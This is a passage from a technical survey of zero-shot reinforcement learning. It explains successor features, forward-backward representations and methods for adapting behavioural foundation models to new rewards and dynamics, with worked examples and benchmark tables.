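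A fair comparison would therefore report performance after one episode, ten episodes and a million steps, separately for new variations and new kinds of task. Newer benchmarks cover part of this. *METTA* (2026) compares recurrent, gradient-based, latent-context and transformer methods on unseen variations of the training tasks, then on the held-out kinds of task in Meta-World's ML-10 and ML-45. Separate scores for these two tests make it harder to mistake success at identifying a new goal position for success at a new kind of task.

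## Learning policies for many rewards before any reward is given

Zero-shot RL needs no training tasks, unlike the methods in the previous section, which learn to infer objectives by practising on them. The agent learns a family of policies in one environment without rewards, and a short calculation selects one of them when a reward function is given. Researchers call such a family a behavioural foundation model (BFM).

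### Successor features

Instead of the discounted visits to every state, successor features track a few properties of states. Barreto and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of such properties, or features:

$$r(s) = \phi(s)^\top w = \sum_i w_i \, \phi_i(s)$$

The features $\phi$ stay the same, and the weights $w$ define the objective. In one of their examples, food and water become more or less desirable as an animal gets hungry or thirsty. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

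$$\psi^\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s, a_0 = a, \pi\Big]$$

A dot product with the weights then gives the action value, $Q^\pi(s, a) = \psi^\pi(s, a)^\top w$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ and following $\pi$ afterwards.

Suppose one policy's successor features are 3 for food and 1 for water, and another's are 1 and 2. For a hungry animal with weights (1, 0), the policies are worth 3 and 1. If thirst changes the weights to (1, 5), they are worth 8 and 11, so the second policy is now better.

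Ordinary RL methods can learn $\psi$, because it satisfies a Bellman equation with features in place of rewards. Regressing observed rewards on the features gives the weights for a new objective.

### Generalised policy improvement

Evaluating old policies is not enough if none of them suits the new reward. Generalised policy improvement builds a better policy out of them. In each state, the agent computes the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value:

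$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s, a)$$

In the earlier corridor with squares A, B and C and a discount factor of 0.5, suppose the agent has stored two policies, "always step right" and "stay put". The new rewards are (0, 2, 0). Starting from A, the first policy is worth 1, because the agent passes through B without stopping, and the second is worth 0. Stepping right once and then staying put is worth 2, so the combined policy steps right. On B, staying put is worth 4 and stepping right is worth 2, so it stays. The combined policy therefore goes from A to B and stops there, which neither stored policy does, and no policy is better.

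Barreto and colleagues prove that if every stored action value is accurate to within $\epsilon$, the new policy is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ worse than the best stored policy, whatever the state. A further bound compares it with the best possible policy for the new reward. It uses a distance between tasks that appears in the work of Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*: the largest difference $\delta_j$ between the new reward and the reward of trained task $j$ in any state. The argument is short:

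1. Changing every reward by at most $\delta_j$ changes the value of any policy by at most $\delta_j/(1-\gamma)$, because the discount weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.
2. Moving to the new task can therefore cost the old task's best policy this much, and can raise the value of a rival policy by the same amount. The old policy falls short of the best new one by at most $2\delta_j/(1-\gamma)$.
3. Generalised policy improvement does at least as well as the best stored policy, apart from the error above. The total shortfall is at most

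$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\min_j \delta_j + \epsilon\Big)$$

If $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector, $\delta_j$ is at most $\phi_{\max} \lVert w_{\text{new}} - w_j \rVert$. The possible loss therefore grows with the distance from the new weights to the nearest trained weights.

This bound can be very loose. If the agent in the corridor had learned its two policies for the rewards (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), the nearer reward would be at a distance of 1 from (0, 2, 0). The bound would then allow a loss of 4, the highest value that any state can have, while the actual loss would be 0. Transfer is therefore guaranteed to be good when the distance is small, but it can also be good when the distance is large.

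### The forward-backward representation

Someone still has to choose the features. Choosing them by hand is difficult if the agent may have to reach any state, since that could take one feature per state. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, let the agent learn features and policies together. Their forward-backward (FB) representation consists of two networks that each output $d$ numbers. The forward network $F(s, a, z)$ describes where the agent will go after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi_z$. The backward network $B(s')$ describes how the agent can get to state $s'$. The method has four steps:

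1. Write the successor measure of every policy as a product, $M^{\pi_z}(s, a, s') = F(s, a, z)^\top B(s') \, \rho(s')$, where $\rho(s')$ is the share of the training data that comes from $s'$.
2. Define the family of policies by $\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s, a, z)^\top z$. Each vector $z$ selects one policy.
3. Train $F$ and $B$ without rewards. Pick a random $z$, an observed step from $s$ to $s_1$, and an unrelated state $s'$ from the data. The predicted visits to $s'$ from $s$ should equal $\gamma$ times the predicted visits from $s_1$, plus 1 if $s$ and $s'$ are the same state. Adjust both networks to reduce the mismatch, then repeat.
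4. When a reward arrives, compute $z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}[r(s) B(s)]$ and run $\pi_{z_r}$.

The policy from the last step is optimal if the factorisation is exact. Value is visits times reward, so the action values of any policy $\pi_z$ under the new reward are

$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s, a) = \sum_{s'} F(s, a, z)^\top B(s') \, \rho(s') \, r(s') = F(s, a, z)^\top z_r$$

For $z = z_r$ this becomes $F(s, a, z_r)^\top z_r$, which $\pi_{z_r}$ maximises in every state. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own action values cannot be improved, so $\pi_{z_r}$ is optimal.

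People can also build $z$ directly. To reach a state $g$ while avoiding a state $h$, Touati and Ollivier set $z = B(g) - \lambda B(h)$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for visiting $h$. These policies succeeded in example runs in mazes, in the game Ms. Pac-Man and with a simulated robot arm. In single-goal tests, FB's success rate rose with $d$, and the best version matched agents trained specifically to reach goals.

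### Fitting z to labelled states

According to Jeen and colleagues, the labelled dataset for a new reward typically contains up to 10,000 states. FB training encourages the outputs of $B$ to be uncorrelated and equal in scale over the data. When they are, the formula in step 4 gives the same answer as a least-squares fit of the reward to the features $\phi = B$.

For example, suppose the three squares of the corridor are equally common in the data and the features are $\phi(\text{A}) = (-1, 1)$, $\phi(\text{B}) = (0, 1)$ and $\phi(\text{C}) = (1, 1)$. The first feature is the position and the second is constant, so the fitted reward is always a linear function of position. Least squares sets $z_1$ to half the difference between the rewards of C and A, and $z_2$ to the average reward.

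| Rewards of A, B, C | Fitted $z$ | Rewards implied by $z$ | Best policy for the implied rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 1, 2) | Go to C, which is correct |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0.33) | (−0.17, 0.33, 0.83) | Go to C, which is correct |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | All policies seem equally good |
| (0, 3, 1) | (0.5, 1.33) | (0.83, 1.33, 1.83) | Go to C, although stopping at B is better |

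Only the first reward is in the span of the features, so some $z$ reproduces it exactly. The second is outside the span, but the fit still gives C the highest reward, so the policy is right. In the third, the part of the reward that distinguishes B is uncorrelated with the features, and the method treats it as zero. In the fourth, the agent walks past B and earns a return of 2 from A, when it could have earned 3.

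The fitting error gives some warning, since the fit leaves 25% of the variation in reward unexplained in the harmless second case and 89% in the fourth. Touati and Ollivier observed a similar problem in a maze. With $d = 25$, the learned features blurred the reward over neighbouring squares, and the agent often stopped right next to its goal.

### When the guarantee holds

The optimality result depends on three conditions.

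The first is that the reward lies in the span of the learned features. Touati and Ollivier prove that in a finite environment, setting $d$ to the number of state-action pairs is enough to put every reward in the span. With fewer dimensions, the guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features.

The second is that the data cover everything the agent could reach. Jeen removed every "left" action from a maze dataset and then asked agents to reach each of two goals. FB overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither goal. A conservative variant, which lowers the estimated values of actions absent from the data, reached both. In another test, FB's predicted values rose as the datasets became smaller and less varied, even though the policies scored badly.

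The third condition is that learning is exact, though small errors reduce the return by only a limited amount. If the average error in the factorised successor measure, relative to the data distribution, is at most $\varepsilon$ from every starting point, the policy's return is at most $3\varepsilon \max|r|/(1-\gamma)$ below the optimum, which is $3\varepsilon$ times the highest conceivable return. But nobody can normally check $\varepsilon$ for a robot, because the true successor measure is unknown.

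### OpTI-BFM: finding z while acting

OpTI-BFM, the method in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, needs no labelled states in advance, because it estimates $z$ from the rewards that the agent receives as it acts. At each step $t$ it does the following:

1. Fit $z$ to all the rewards so far: $\hat{z}_t = V_t^{-1} \sum_i \phi(s_i) r_i$, where $V_t = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^\top$. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable when there is little data.
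2. Draw an ellipsoid around $\hat{z}_t$ that should contain the true $z$. It is narrow in directions that the agent has tested often and wide in the others.
3. Choose the policy that would do best if the most favourable $z$ in the ellipsoid were the true one. This amounts to maximising

$$\psi(s_t, z)^\top \hat{z}_t + \beta \sqrt{\psi(s_t, z)^\top V_t^{-1} \psi(s_t, z)}$$

4. Take one action with that policy, record the reward and return to the first operation.

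The first term is the return that the current estimate predicts, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty, scaled by $\beta$. Suppose there are two rooms, each with its own 0-or-1 feature, and the agent plans only one step ahead. With $\lambda = 1$, after nine steps in the first room with a reward of 1 each time, the estimate for that room is 0.9 and its uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. The second room has an estimate of 0 and an uncertainty of 1. If $\beta = 2$, the scores are 1.53 and 2, so the agent tries the second room. If it finds no reward there, that room's score falls to 1.41 and the agent goes back after one step.

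The experiments covered twelve tasks, four for each of three simulated robots, and used a BFM trained with FB. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, OpTI-BFM matched a reference agent that had used 50,000 labelled states. It learned more slowly when it could change $z$ only between episodes. It also did poorly at following a target speed that changed during a run, until the researchers gave older rewards less weight.

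For the version that changes $z$ between episodes, the total return lost over $n$ episodes provably grows no faster than roughly $d\sqrt{n}$, so the average loss per episode shrinks. The proof assumes exact successor features, a reward that lies in their span apart from random noise, and an exact solution to the maximisation in the third operation.

Unlike the agents in the previous section, this one learns to explore a new objective without having practised on training tasks. The test tasks were favourable, because their graded rewards give information about $z$ at almost every step. A single distant goal would give the agent much less information. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) developed a very similar method but tested it only on a 9-by-9 grid.

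### Can one representation really serve all rewards?

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) makes two theoretical objections to the FB paper.

The first concerns size. Zheng and colleagues show that a product of two matrices can equal the successor measure only if $d$ is at least $n$, the number of state-action pairs, because the successor measure is an $n \times n$ matrix of full rank. Touati and Ollivier had already shown that $n$ dimensions are enough. Zheng and colleagues also prove that for any smaller $d$, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the predicted optimal values. These errors are best judged relative to the size of the reward, since multiplying a reward by 1,000 makes the errors in its values larger too. With continuous states, $d$ would have to be infinite, so no finite FB model of a continuous environment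 can be exact for all rewards.

An agent can behave well with much less than an exact successor measure. Touati and Ollivier describe a ring of $k$ squares on which the agent can step either way or stay. A two-dimensional representation is enough for it to reach any square, however large $k$ is. If $B$ encodes the goal square as a point on a circle, and $F$ encodes the square that an action leads to in the same way, their dot product is largest for the action that brings the agent closest to the goal. The rank objection therefore applies to handling all rewards, but not to handling a wide range of useful ones.

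The second objection is that training may not converge. For a fixed policy, each Bellman update multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge. In FB, the policy depends on $F$ while the correct $F$ depends on the policy, and Zheng and colleagues prove that because of this, the updates are no longer guaranteed to shrink the error in this way. The usual proof of convergence therefore doesn't apply, and whether FB converges for other reasons is an open question.

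They then tested FB in a world with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the right answers. After 100,000 training steps, the error in the successor measure ratio $F^\top B$ was still 0.04, and the policies had a KL divergence of 0.01 from the optimal ones. Because that divergence is small, the test is stronger evidence that FB learns inexactly than that its policies are bad.

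The proposed alternative, one-step FB, learns the successor measure of the single policy that collected the data, then chooses actions that improve on that policy for the given reward. In the three-state world, its errors fell below $10^{-7}$ within 40,000 steps, though its target was easier to learn. Unlike FB, it is not guaranteed to find an optimal policy, even in principle, because one round of improvement may not be enough.

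Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods and five others on two standard offline benchmarks. ExORL contains data that exploring agents collected without rewards, and OGBench contains goal-reaching tasks in navigation and object handling. The first four rows below show average returns out of 1,000, and the rest show success rates in per cent.

| Domain | FB | One-step FB | Best of the other five |
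|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Jaco robot arm | 10 | 22 | 23 |
| Ant robot in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Ant robot in a maze with teleporters | 16 | 11 | 29 |
| Moving one cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Scene with several objects | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| Moving one cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Scene with several objects, from images | 13 | 16 | 11 |

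One-step FB has a higher average than FB in eight of the ten domains, but only the differences on Cheetah, Quadruped and Jaco clearly exceed the variation between training runs. One-step FB has no guarantee of optimality, so FB's guarantee evidently contributes little to its performance in practice. No method does well in every domain, and all of them fail most of the time on several object-handling tasks.

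### Better rewards to train on

One remedy changes the random vectors $z$ used in training. Most methods draw them uniformly from all directions. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that most of these directions correspond to objectives on which the agent's behaviour makes almost no difference. A policy's return is the dot product of $z$ and the policy's discounted feature totals. Suppose two policies' totals differ by a vector of length 1 in 100 dimensions. A $z$ of length 1 in the direction of that vector gives returns that differ by 1, but a random $z$ of the same length typically gives a difference of only about 0.1, which can be small enough for noise to hide which policy is better.

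One solution is to sum the discounted features of a stretch of recorded behaviour and use the direction of the sum as $z$. The agent then trains on objectives that reward things it can do. This raised performance on unseen rewards by an average of 20% across several environments and methods.

The training objectives matter here for the same reason as in meta-RL. A BFM has no hand-designed training tasks, but it is trained on a distribution over $z$. Drawing $z$ from recorded behaviour focuses training on objectives like those behaviours, which suits benchmarks whose test tasks are walking, running and jumping. It might help less, or even hurt, if the new objective requires behaviour that is rare in the data.

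### Fitting z for behaviour

Other remedies leave the trained networks alone and improve the choice of $z$. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, start from a bound on the return that an agent loses by optimising a fitted reward $\hat{r}$ instead of the true reward $r$:

$$\text{loss} \le \lVert \Delta M \rVert_1 \cdot \lVert \Delta r \rVert_\infty$$

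Here $\Delta r$ is the error in the fitted reward, and $\Delta M$ is the difference between the state visits of the best policies for $\hat{r}$ and $r$. The loss is zero if either factor is zero. This explains the second row of the corridor table, where the fitted rewards were wrong but the behaviour was right. Least squares reduces only the reward error, and it gives the most weight to the most common states, which often have low rewards.

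Their method, BLS, starts from the least-squares answer and divides the labelled states into a high-reward set $G$ and a low-reward set $N$. It then adjusts $z$ to minimise

$$\log \sum_{s \in G} e^{-\phi(s)^\top z} + \log \sum_{s \in N} e^{\phi(s)^\top z} + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_s\big[(\phi(s)^\top z - \phi(s)^\top \hat{z})^2\big]$$

The first two terms push the fitted rewards of the two sets apart, and the third keeps them near the least-squares fit $\hat{z}$. Suppose a corridor of five squares has rewards of 2, 2, 0, 0 and 2.5, and the features again allow only straight lines. Least squares gives a line that falls by 0.1 per square, which sends the agent to the left end. If $G$ contains only the fifth square and $\lambda$ is small, BLS makes the line rise instead and sends the agent to the right end, where the reward is highest. BLS can't fix the (0, 3, 1) example above, because no straight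 line peaks in the middle.

Tu and colleagues tested BLS on nine OGBench domains with five ways of learning the features. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

| Features | Robot and object readings: least squares | Robot and object readings: BLS | Images: least squares | Images: BLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 30.3 |
| ICVF | 25.8 | 28.3 | 23.2 | 23.3 |
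| HILP | 31.1 | 39.1 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| FB | 40.8 | 44.8 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6 | 45.3 | 35.7 | 39.8 |

They also tested BLS on a simulated humanoid, using a BFM that combines FB training with a preference for movements that resemble human motion capture. BLS improved the return on 42 of 45 tasks, with the largest gains on crawling and raising the arms. It also improved the return on 18 of 20 tasks with simpler simulated robots. The gains on these two benchmarks, where rewards are graded, were generally smaller than on OGBench, where the agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal.

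In one of their tests, adding more features, as is usually advised, lowered the success rate. With HILP features in a medium-sized maze and a fixed number of labelled states, least squares fell from 74.3% at $d = 50$ to 9.2% at $d = 500$, while BLS fell from 87.7% to 79.6%. More dimensions can bring more rewards into the span, but they also make $z$ harder to estimate.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ZOL, a method that uses $F$ and $B$ to estimate how much more often each policy would visit a state than the dataset does. ZOL reweights the labelled rewards accordingly to estimate the policy's return, then searches for the $z$ with the highest estimate while penalising policies that stray far from the data. Asadulaev and colleagues report consistent gains, including on the humanoid. On OGBench, however, Tu and colleagues found that ZOL averaged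 40.2%, against 40.8% for least squares. ZOL did much better in the scene with several objects (33.5% against 7.6%) and much worse in some mazes.

Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. On the same large ant maze, FB with an ordinary fit scores 25% in Zheng and colleagues' experiments and 52% in Tu and colleagues'. This gap is larger than the improvement from most of the remedies, so only comparisons within one paper, with shared code and settings, give much evidence about which method is better.

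### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Even a perfect FB model covers only objectives that can be written as a sum of rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) considers objectives that depend on the whole pattern of state visits, such as exploring evenly or matching the behaviour in a demonstration.

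Their counterexample to FB has one state and two actions, and the objective is to use both actions equally often. The only optimal policy chooses each with probability 0.5. But FB's policies take whichever action has the higher value, and if the values are equal, they may always take the same one. FB can therefore satisfy all its training conditions without containing the optimal policy.

Soft FB adds a bonus for randomness during training, so an action's probability rises smoothly with its value. In the example, equal values now give probabilities of 0.5 each, and a value difference of 0.85 gives 0.7 and 0.3. The length of $z$ controls the randomness, from a uniform policy at length zero to a nearly deterministic one as the length approaches 1.

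Bagatella and colleagues prove that, with exact training, the resulting family contains a policy arbitrarily close to optimal for any differentiable function of the visits. The proof does not give a formula for that policy's $z$, so at test time the method has to try many values, use the learned successor measure to predict the visits each would produce, and keep the best. This search takes more computation than a least-squares fit and may miss the best policy even when the family contains it.

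## Adapting when the objective and the environment are both new

A behavioural foundation model can handle many new rewards, but only in the environment that supplied its training data. A household robot may face both rooms and chores that differ from those in training. Training the model on data from many environments without further changes makes it perform worse, even in the environments it has already seen.

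### Why data from several environments interfere

In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin and colleagues show the problem in a 9-by-9 grid where the open doors vary between episodes. The agent sees its own coordinates but not the doors. The researchers trained forward-backward (FB) models on random movements from two layouts, first separately and then mixed. For one square and one goal, they drew many random policy vectors $z$ and checked which action each policy preferred. With a single layout, most policies agreed on the action that leads to the open door. With mixed data, the policies disagreed, and the agent's policy was suboptimal in every layout, including those in the training data.

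FB cannot do better here, because it computes $z$ from the reward alone. If two layouts have the same goal, they also have the same $z$, so an agent on the same square takes the same action in both, even if the correct actions differ.

Bobrin and colleagues describe the failure as averaging future visits over all the dynamics in the data. Since FB learns from single steps, the result can be worse than an ordinary average. Suppose the agent is in front of a door that is open in half of the layouts, with a reward of 1 for reaching the square behind it and a discount factor of 0.9. Half of the recorded attempts pass through the door and half bump into it. The model therefore learns that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, and that a failed attempt can be repeated with the same chance:

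$$V = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9\,V, \quad \text{so } V \approx 0.91$$

The true value of pushing forward is 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is closed. A six-step detour has a value of only $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, so the agent pushes at a closed door for the whole episode. This is consistent with results from a larger four-room maze, where plain FB learned policies that ignored the walls.

### A bound on the loss

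Bobrin and colleagues also derive a limit on how much return the agent loses when a model covers $k$ environments. If no reward is larger than $R$ in size, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q^*_r - Q^{\pi}_r\big] \le \frac{3R}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\varepsilon_k + \Delta_{\text{est}}\big)$$

The left side is the expected gap between the best policy and the agent's policy $\pi$. The bound has the same form as the earlier one for FB in a single environment, but splits the error into two parts. The approximation error $\varepsilon_k$ is the error that would remain in the worst of the $k$ environments if training found the best possible $F$ and $B$. The estimation error $\Delta_{\text{est}}$ is the distance between those ideal networks and the trained ones.

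Adding an environment cannot reduce the approximation error $\varepsilon_k$, because the worst case over a longer list is at least as bad as over a shorter one. But more environments may also bring more data, which can reduce $\Delta_{\text{est}}$, so the bound does not imply that the agent will perform worse. The proof covers only the $k$ environments included in $\varepsilon_k$, so it gives no guarantee for an unseen one.

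### Belief-FB and Rotation-FB

The remedy is to give the model some evidence about which environment it is in. Belief-FB does this in three stages:

1. A transformer encoder receives a set of recorded steps from one environment, without rewards, and outputs a vector $h$. It learns by helping a second network predict each next state from $h$, the current state and the action. A useful $h$ therefore has to carry information about the dynamics.
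2. The forward network takes $h$ as an extra input, so its predictions can differ between layouts. The backward network stays the same for all environments, because giving it $h$ as well made the results worse.
3. In a new environment, the agent first explores at random for about one episode. The encoder computes $h$ from this record, and the reward determines $z$ as usual.

This resembles the beliefs of the meta-RL agents described earlier, but $h$ covers only the environment.

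Rotation-FB also changes how training draws $z$. Plain FB draws many of its vectors evenly from all directions, so policies for conflicting layouts share the same region. Rotation-FB draws $z$ from a cone around $h$, which gives environments with different dynamics different regions. A parameter $\kappa$ sets how narrow the cones are. Cones that are too wide overlap, while cones that are too narrow make the policies within them too similar. In theory, the approximation error then depends on the fullest cone instead of on $k$. However, the proof assumes that each cone has its own network weights, while in the real networks the cones share weights.

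Bobrin and colleagues tested the methods on 20 unseen four-room layouts, 20 unseen mazes, an ant-like robot in wind, and a robot arm among several objects. They trained the ant with 16 wind directions from three quarters of the circle and tested it with four from the remaining quarter. They trained the arm with friction between 0.4 and 1.0 and tested it with friction between 0.1 and 0.3. Each cell below gives the score in seen environments, then in unseen ones. The ant's scores are returns, and the others are on a scale from 0 to 1.

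| Method | Four rooms | Mazes | Ant in wind | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 390 / 250 | 0.40 / 0.20 |
| HILP | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.25 | 410 / 410 | 0.50 / 0.30 |
| FB with a label for each environment | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.92 / 0.08 | 780 / 50 | 0.95 / 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.76 / 0.45 | 680 / 550 | 0.60 / 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 740 / 640 | 0.70 / 0.55 |

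As the row with labels shows, an arbitrary label removes almost all the interference in familiar environments but is useless in new ones. The vector $h$ does slightly worse in familiar environments but much better in new ones, because similar dynamics produce similar vectors. In the ant experiment, the vectors lay almost exactly on a circle, in the order of the wind directions, and the vectors for the four unseen directions fell in the corresponding gap.

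Belief-FB improved quickly as the number of training layouts rose to about 25, and gained less than 3% after that. More environments helped overall, which supports the caution about the bound. However, the objectives in these tests were simple, either reaching a few fixed squares or running forward, so the experiments are better evidence about new environments than about unusual objectives. Random exploration may also fail to reveal the dynamics in more complex worlds.

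### If the agent knows what has changed

A method can also skip inference and receive the changed parameters directly. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, describe each task by a vector of reward weights $w$ and a vector of dynamics weights. They extend generalised policy improvement, which chooses among stored policies, to tasks where both vectors are new. If learning is exact, the loss is at most

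$$\frac{2\phi_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big[\min_j\Big(\lVert w - w_j\rVert + \frac{\kappa_j \lVert w_j\rVert}{1-\gamma}\Big) + \frac{\gamma \lVert w\rVert}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max_j \kappa_j\Big]$$

Here $w_j$ is the vector of reward weights for stored task $j$, and $\kappa_j$ (unrelated to the cone parameter above) is an upper bound on how much that task's transition probabilities differ from those of the new task. If every stored task has the same dynamics as the new one, every $\kappa_j$ is zero and the bound reduces to the earlier one for new rewards.

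The dynamics terms grow much faster than the reward term. Take $\gamma = 0.9$, $\phi_{\max} = 1$ and weight vectors of length 1, so that no return can exceed 10. A difference of 0.1 in the reward weights allows a loss of 2. If the reward weights match but every $\kappa_j$ is 0.1, meaning that up to 5% of the probability leads to different states, the bound allows a loss of 200, so it guarantees nothing. One stored task with similar rewards is enough to keep the reward term small, but the last term requires all the stored dynamics to be similar, because any stored policy might determine the next action.

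Performance can be far better than the bound suggests. Nikulski and colleagues trained an agent on a 3-by-4 grid with four combinations of two slip probabilities and two step penalties. They tested it on 620 combinations, giving it the true parameters each time. It chose the best action in 93.6% of states, against 86.7% for a baseline with the same training data but no representation of the dynamics. A version trained with a single step penalty reached 91.3%, so varying the reward during training added little here. Nearly all the test values also lay between the training values.

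Another option is to correct only $z$, without retraining the policies. In *Latent Adaptation of Foundation Policies for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Da, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026) start with a model trained in a simulator and collect a small reward-labelled dataset in the target environment. They fit $z$ to the simulator and target data, giving the target data more weight, and a small network then adjusts $z$ using a summary of the states visited. However, this method can only select from behaviours that the model learned under the simulator's dynamics.

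### ColorGrid: varying environments and rewards separately

In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby and colleagues first compare the two families of methods in ColorGrid, the toy world in which each cell has its own reward. The agent must find the best cell in an $n \times n$ grid and stay there. A hidden permutation $c_d$ scrambles the cell labels in its observations, so crossing a boundary makes its observed position jump to an apparently unrelated cell. The rewards, $c_r$, are also hidden. The 9-by-9 version has $81!$ possible permutations, more than $10^{120}$, and the agent has six episodes to work out its task.

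This design lets the researchers vary the numbers of training environments and rewards independently. They trained both methods on data from random movement. The meta-RL agent, a version of RL², needed many environments and many rewards before it did well on held-out tasks. When trained on few rewards, it overfit to them. The BFM adapted to new rewards in a single environment, as intended, but its performance collapsed once the data came from several environments.

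Meta-RL therefore fails because it trains on too few objectives, while the BFM fails because it can't distinguish between its environments. The held-out rewards came from the same random distribution as the training rewards, so this experiment tests new values but not new kinds of objective.

### A learned context for the dynamics

Grigsby and colleagues first address the BFM's problem with a sequence model that estimates the current dynamics, $\tilde{c}_t$, from the agent's history at every step. The model trains without rewards by inferring which action led from one moment to the next and predicting the next moment's internal representation. The BFM then treats the state and $\tilde{c}_t$ together as its state. Unlike Belief-FB, the method does not need a separate exploratory episode before the agent starts.

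In ColorGrid, this restored the BFM's ability to adapt, and performance on held-out tasks rose with the number of training tasks. The researchers also tested the idea on a simulated humanoid that had to imitate recorded human movements while wind and gravity varied. The table gives the average error in joint position, so lower is better.

| Training | Familiar dynamics | Dynamics outside the training range |
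|---|---|---|
| No variation in wind or gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied, no context | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Varied, context trained to predict the next state | 125.3 | 149.3 |
| Varied, context trained to predict the next representation | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Without a context, varied training raised the error under familiar dynamics by 15.5. The best context reduced that increase by 11.2. Outside the training range, the context added only a little to the benefit of varied training. A robot's builder might therefore accept some extra error under familiar dynamics in return for robustness to unfamiliar ones, even without a way to infer the dynamics.

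### MetaBFM: two critics and two weights

Grigsby and colleagues combine this context with meta-RL in a method called MetaBFM. One policy learns from two critics, networks that estimate how good an action is:

- $Q_{SF}$ is the BFM's usual estimate from successor features, $\psi(s,a,z)^\top z$.
- $Q_R$ learns from rewards received during training. These are a mixture of the real task reward $r_e$ and a curiosity reward $r_i$, in the proportion $\beta r_e + (1-\beta) r_i$.

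The policy learns to choose actions that maximise

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q_{SF} + \alpha\,Q_R$$

Suppose $Q_{SF}$ is 4 for going left and 2 for going right, while $Q_R$ is 1 for left and 4 for right. The totals are $4 - 3\alpha$ and $2 + 2\alpha$, so the policy should go left if $\alpha$ is below 0.4 and right if it is above. During training, the method repeatedly samples $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and gives them to the policy as inputs, so a user can set them at test time without retraining.

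| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Mode | What the policy pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Reward inference | The objective described by the current $z$ |
| 1 | 0 | Exploration | New states and better knowledge of the dynamics |
| 1 | 1 | Reward-following | The task reward, as in ordinary meta-RL |

In reward-inference mode, the agent estimates $z$ from the rewards it receives, using a variant of OpTI-BFM that draws a plausible $z$ at random at each step instead of choosing the most optimistic one. In reward-following mode, the policy identifies the objective using its memory, which it learned to use on the training rewards.

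The curiosity reward depends on what the agent has already seen in the current trial, so it encourages exploration at test time as well as during training. When rewards in ColorGrid were sparse, starting with a high $\alpha$ and then lowering it worked better than using $\alpha = 0$ throughout. Curiosity also matters for training. In a separate test on standard control tasks, BFMs that collected their own data explored too little of the environment, so they did much worse than BFMs trained on existing exploratory datasets.

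Grigsby and colleagues also tried a simpler design that uses the available rewards to improve the BFM's features. The features predicted rewards better, but the effect on behaviour was mixed, which is a reason to use a separate critic for the real rewards.

In ColorGrid, the combined policy had the benefits of both methods. Reward inference avoided meta-RL's overfitting when there were few training objectives, and reward-following matched the meta-RL baseline when there were many.

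### Wind: goals in a missing quadrant

The Wind experiment tests agents on goals outside the training support. An agent starts at the centre of a circle of radius 1 and has to find a hidden goal on the circle, while a constant hidden wind pushes it off course. Each action moves it by up to 0.1 along each axis, and the wind by up to 0.08. Against the strongest headwind it advances by 0.02 per step, so reaching a goal straight ahead takes 50 of the 75 steps in an episode. The reward rises as the agent gets closer, with a bonus at the goal. Training used 80 winds and 80 goals, with no goals in the upper-left quadrant.

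MetaBFM nearly matched meta-RL on new tasks with goals in the other three quadrants. On goals in the missing quadrant, its reward-inference mode did significantly better. It kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although training trials had lasted only three. Grigsby and colleagues suggest this is possible because MetaBFM estimates the objective outside the network. A regression handles the thousandth reward the same way as the tenth, whereas a network trained only on short trials may not be able to use a long record.

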